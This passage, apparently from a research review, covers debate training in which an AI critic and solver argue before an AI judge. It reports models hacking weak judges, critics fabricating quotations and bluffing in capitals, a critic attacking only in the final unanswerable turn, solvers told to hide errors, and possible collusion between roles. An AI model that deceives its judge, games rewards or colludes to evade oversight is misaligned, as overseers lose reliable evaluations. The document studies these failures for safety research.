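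When a real critic took part, these comments did not appear even late in training. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression. It based its answer on a lower limit for one quantity without checking that the quantity could reach that limit. The critic explained in a few sentences that the quantity could not reach it. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed with the critic and rejected the answer.

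In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at maths then transferred to new problems much less well, but skill at convincing the judge transferred nearly as well as before. They suspect hacking transfers more easily because a judge makes similar errors on every kind of problem, whereas a mathematical method helps only with some.

The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the error. These solvers began with much lower accuracy, but the rewards led them to abandon the instruction during training, and their accuracy peaked at levels similar to those of ordinary solvers. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a policy's prompt may be much easier to override than a goal the policy acquired in training.

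### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it would depend more on the debate. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the truth, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, probably because the critique had already kept it stable.

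The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. It put these claims in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A rebuttal can therefore repair some of the damage a critic does, since the solver can easily point out that it never wrote the words the critic quoted.

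### How the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the judge was biased towards long ones, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can tailor its critique to the solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive any critique.

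The researchers regard this as the likely result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. Length limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Instructions did not prevent it. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws, and early in training the critic often conceded. But the opposed rewards give almost nothing for conceding, and by the end the critic rarely did it. Critics with this prompt ended up behaving the same way as critics told to argue against the solution.

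The main runs also rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected an answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested whether a critic could learn to convince the judge of the truth. They took fixed solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the answer key to train two critics. The first only had to say whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The second was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones but had difficulty persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

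In a concurrent experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve and criticise competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The solver became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more of its correct answers because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver had almost mastered these problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues artificially restricted its reasoning.

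The solver improved while its judge got worse, probably because training compares each answer with others to the same problem. Suppose that without the critic, the judge votes for right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time, and that the critic's bluffs lower both figures by 40 points. The gap between right and wrong answers stays the same, and so do the advantages that GRPO calculates. Training suffers only if bluffs work better against right answers than against wrong ones, or if the judge rejects nearly everything, leaving few differences between answers. But a developer who used the same judge to decide which answers to release would now reject half of the right ones.

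### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Gould and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a method that needs less compute. They sampled many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then used best-of-n selection to imitate the effect of training each role.

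For example, suppose solution A wins 80% of the judge's votes against a typical critique but 30% against the most damaging one, while solution B wins 70% and 60% respectively. A would rank higher with an untrained critic, and B would rank higher with an optimised one. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critique made the selected solutions more accurate, but that choosing the most damaging critiques added little.

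The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n can select only from outputs that the models already produce, so it can't show what a solver would learn over a long training run. During such a run, the solver can gradually find the errors that a fixed critic misses, just as it can with a fixed judge. A critic may therefore help at first without training but need training to keep helping. The evidence on both sides is thin, since Gould and colleagues used only 28 problems in their main analysis and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with fixed critics.

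### Which judges an untrained critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks more closely at how the judge uses a critique. A policy answered hard coding problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed and why. Unlike the trained critics, this one had no incentive to object to a right answer. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the answer. For comparison, the judge also ruled on answers that the policy had defended with no critic present.

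The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. For right answers, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

They calculated the same figure for wrong answers, counting a correct rejection as a success, and averaged the two. Judges A and B in the first section would score 0.63 and 0.76. The table shows the critic's effect on this score in percentage points. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the answer itself, without and with a critic.

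| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
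| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in these pairings kept checking the answers and ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. They improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it.

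In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this generation-verification gap did not predict where a critic would help. That depended on whether the critic had knowledge the judge lacked. But five pairings are too few to separate this explanation from general ability, because the two judges that gained nothing were also among the least capable models.

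Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in this study. In the pairings where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals did help their weakened judge. The results probably differ because the critic here was untrained and free to agree, so it had little incentive to mislead the judge and left little for a rebuttal to correct.

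Debate can also make a capable judge less accurate. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Still, the two models were about equally accurate before the debate, so a judge's initial accuracy may not predict how well it will handle an argument.

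### When a critic helps and when it adds errors

A simple calculation brings these results together. Suppose the critic objects to every answer, as trained critics nearly do, and the judge rejects an answer only if it believes the objection. Let f be the share of wrong answers in which the critic finds the real flaw. For the remaining wrong answers, and for all the right ones, it bluffs. Let v be the chance that the judge believes a valid objection and b the chance that it believes a bluff. Youden's J is then:

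J = f × (v − b)

The critic improves the rewards only if this exceeds the judge's J without a critic. The table uses invented figures, in which that J is 0.40.

| Critic | Finds the real flaw (f) | Judge believes a valid objection (v) | Judge believes a bluff (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled critic | 50% | 80% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Skilled critic | 80% | 80% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Skilled critic that has learned to bluff | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.24 |
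| The same critic, with rebuttals that expose half of its bluffs | 80% | 80% | 25% | 0.44 |

The unskilled critic does slightly more harm than good, which resembles the result for pairings where the critic was no better than the judge. The bluffing critic finds as many errors as the honest one but leaves the judge worse off than having no critic. Word limits and rebuttals help by making bluffs less convincing. But a very tight word limit could backfire if it also made valid objections less convincing.

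Using the policy as its own critic should help f keep pace as the policy improves. But f is zero for any error that the model can't recognise in either role, however long it trains. The critic is also rewarded for bluffing more convincingly, and nothing in the method ensures that the judge gets better at recognising bluffs. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it could often check an objection by doing the mathematics. A judge much further behind its policy would more often have to rely on the critic's objections without being able to check them.

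Kenton and colleagues have tested this training only in mathematics. In other subjects, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. For such tasks, they suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues found that a small policy could learn to deceive much stronger judges, which is a reason not to rely on that measure alone. The method also assumes that both players try to win. If a model were already misaligned enough to cooperate with itself across the two roles, the critic could let bad answers pass, and debate would give no protection.

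*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that developers first check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. If the critic is still being trained, developers would need to repeat the check during training, using problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded at the start of training but rarely did by the end, so testing it before training would have revealed little about its later bluffs.
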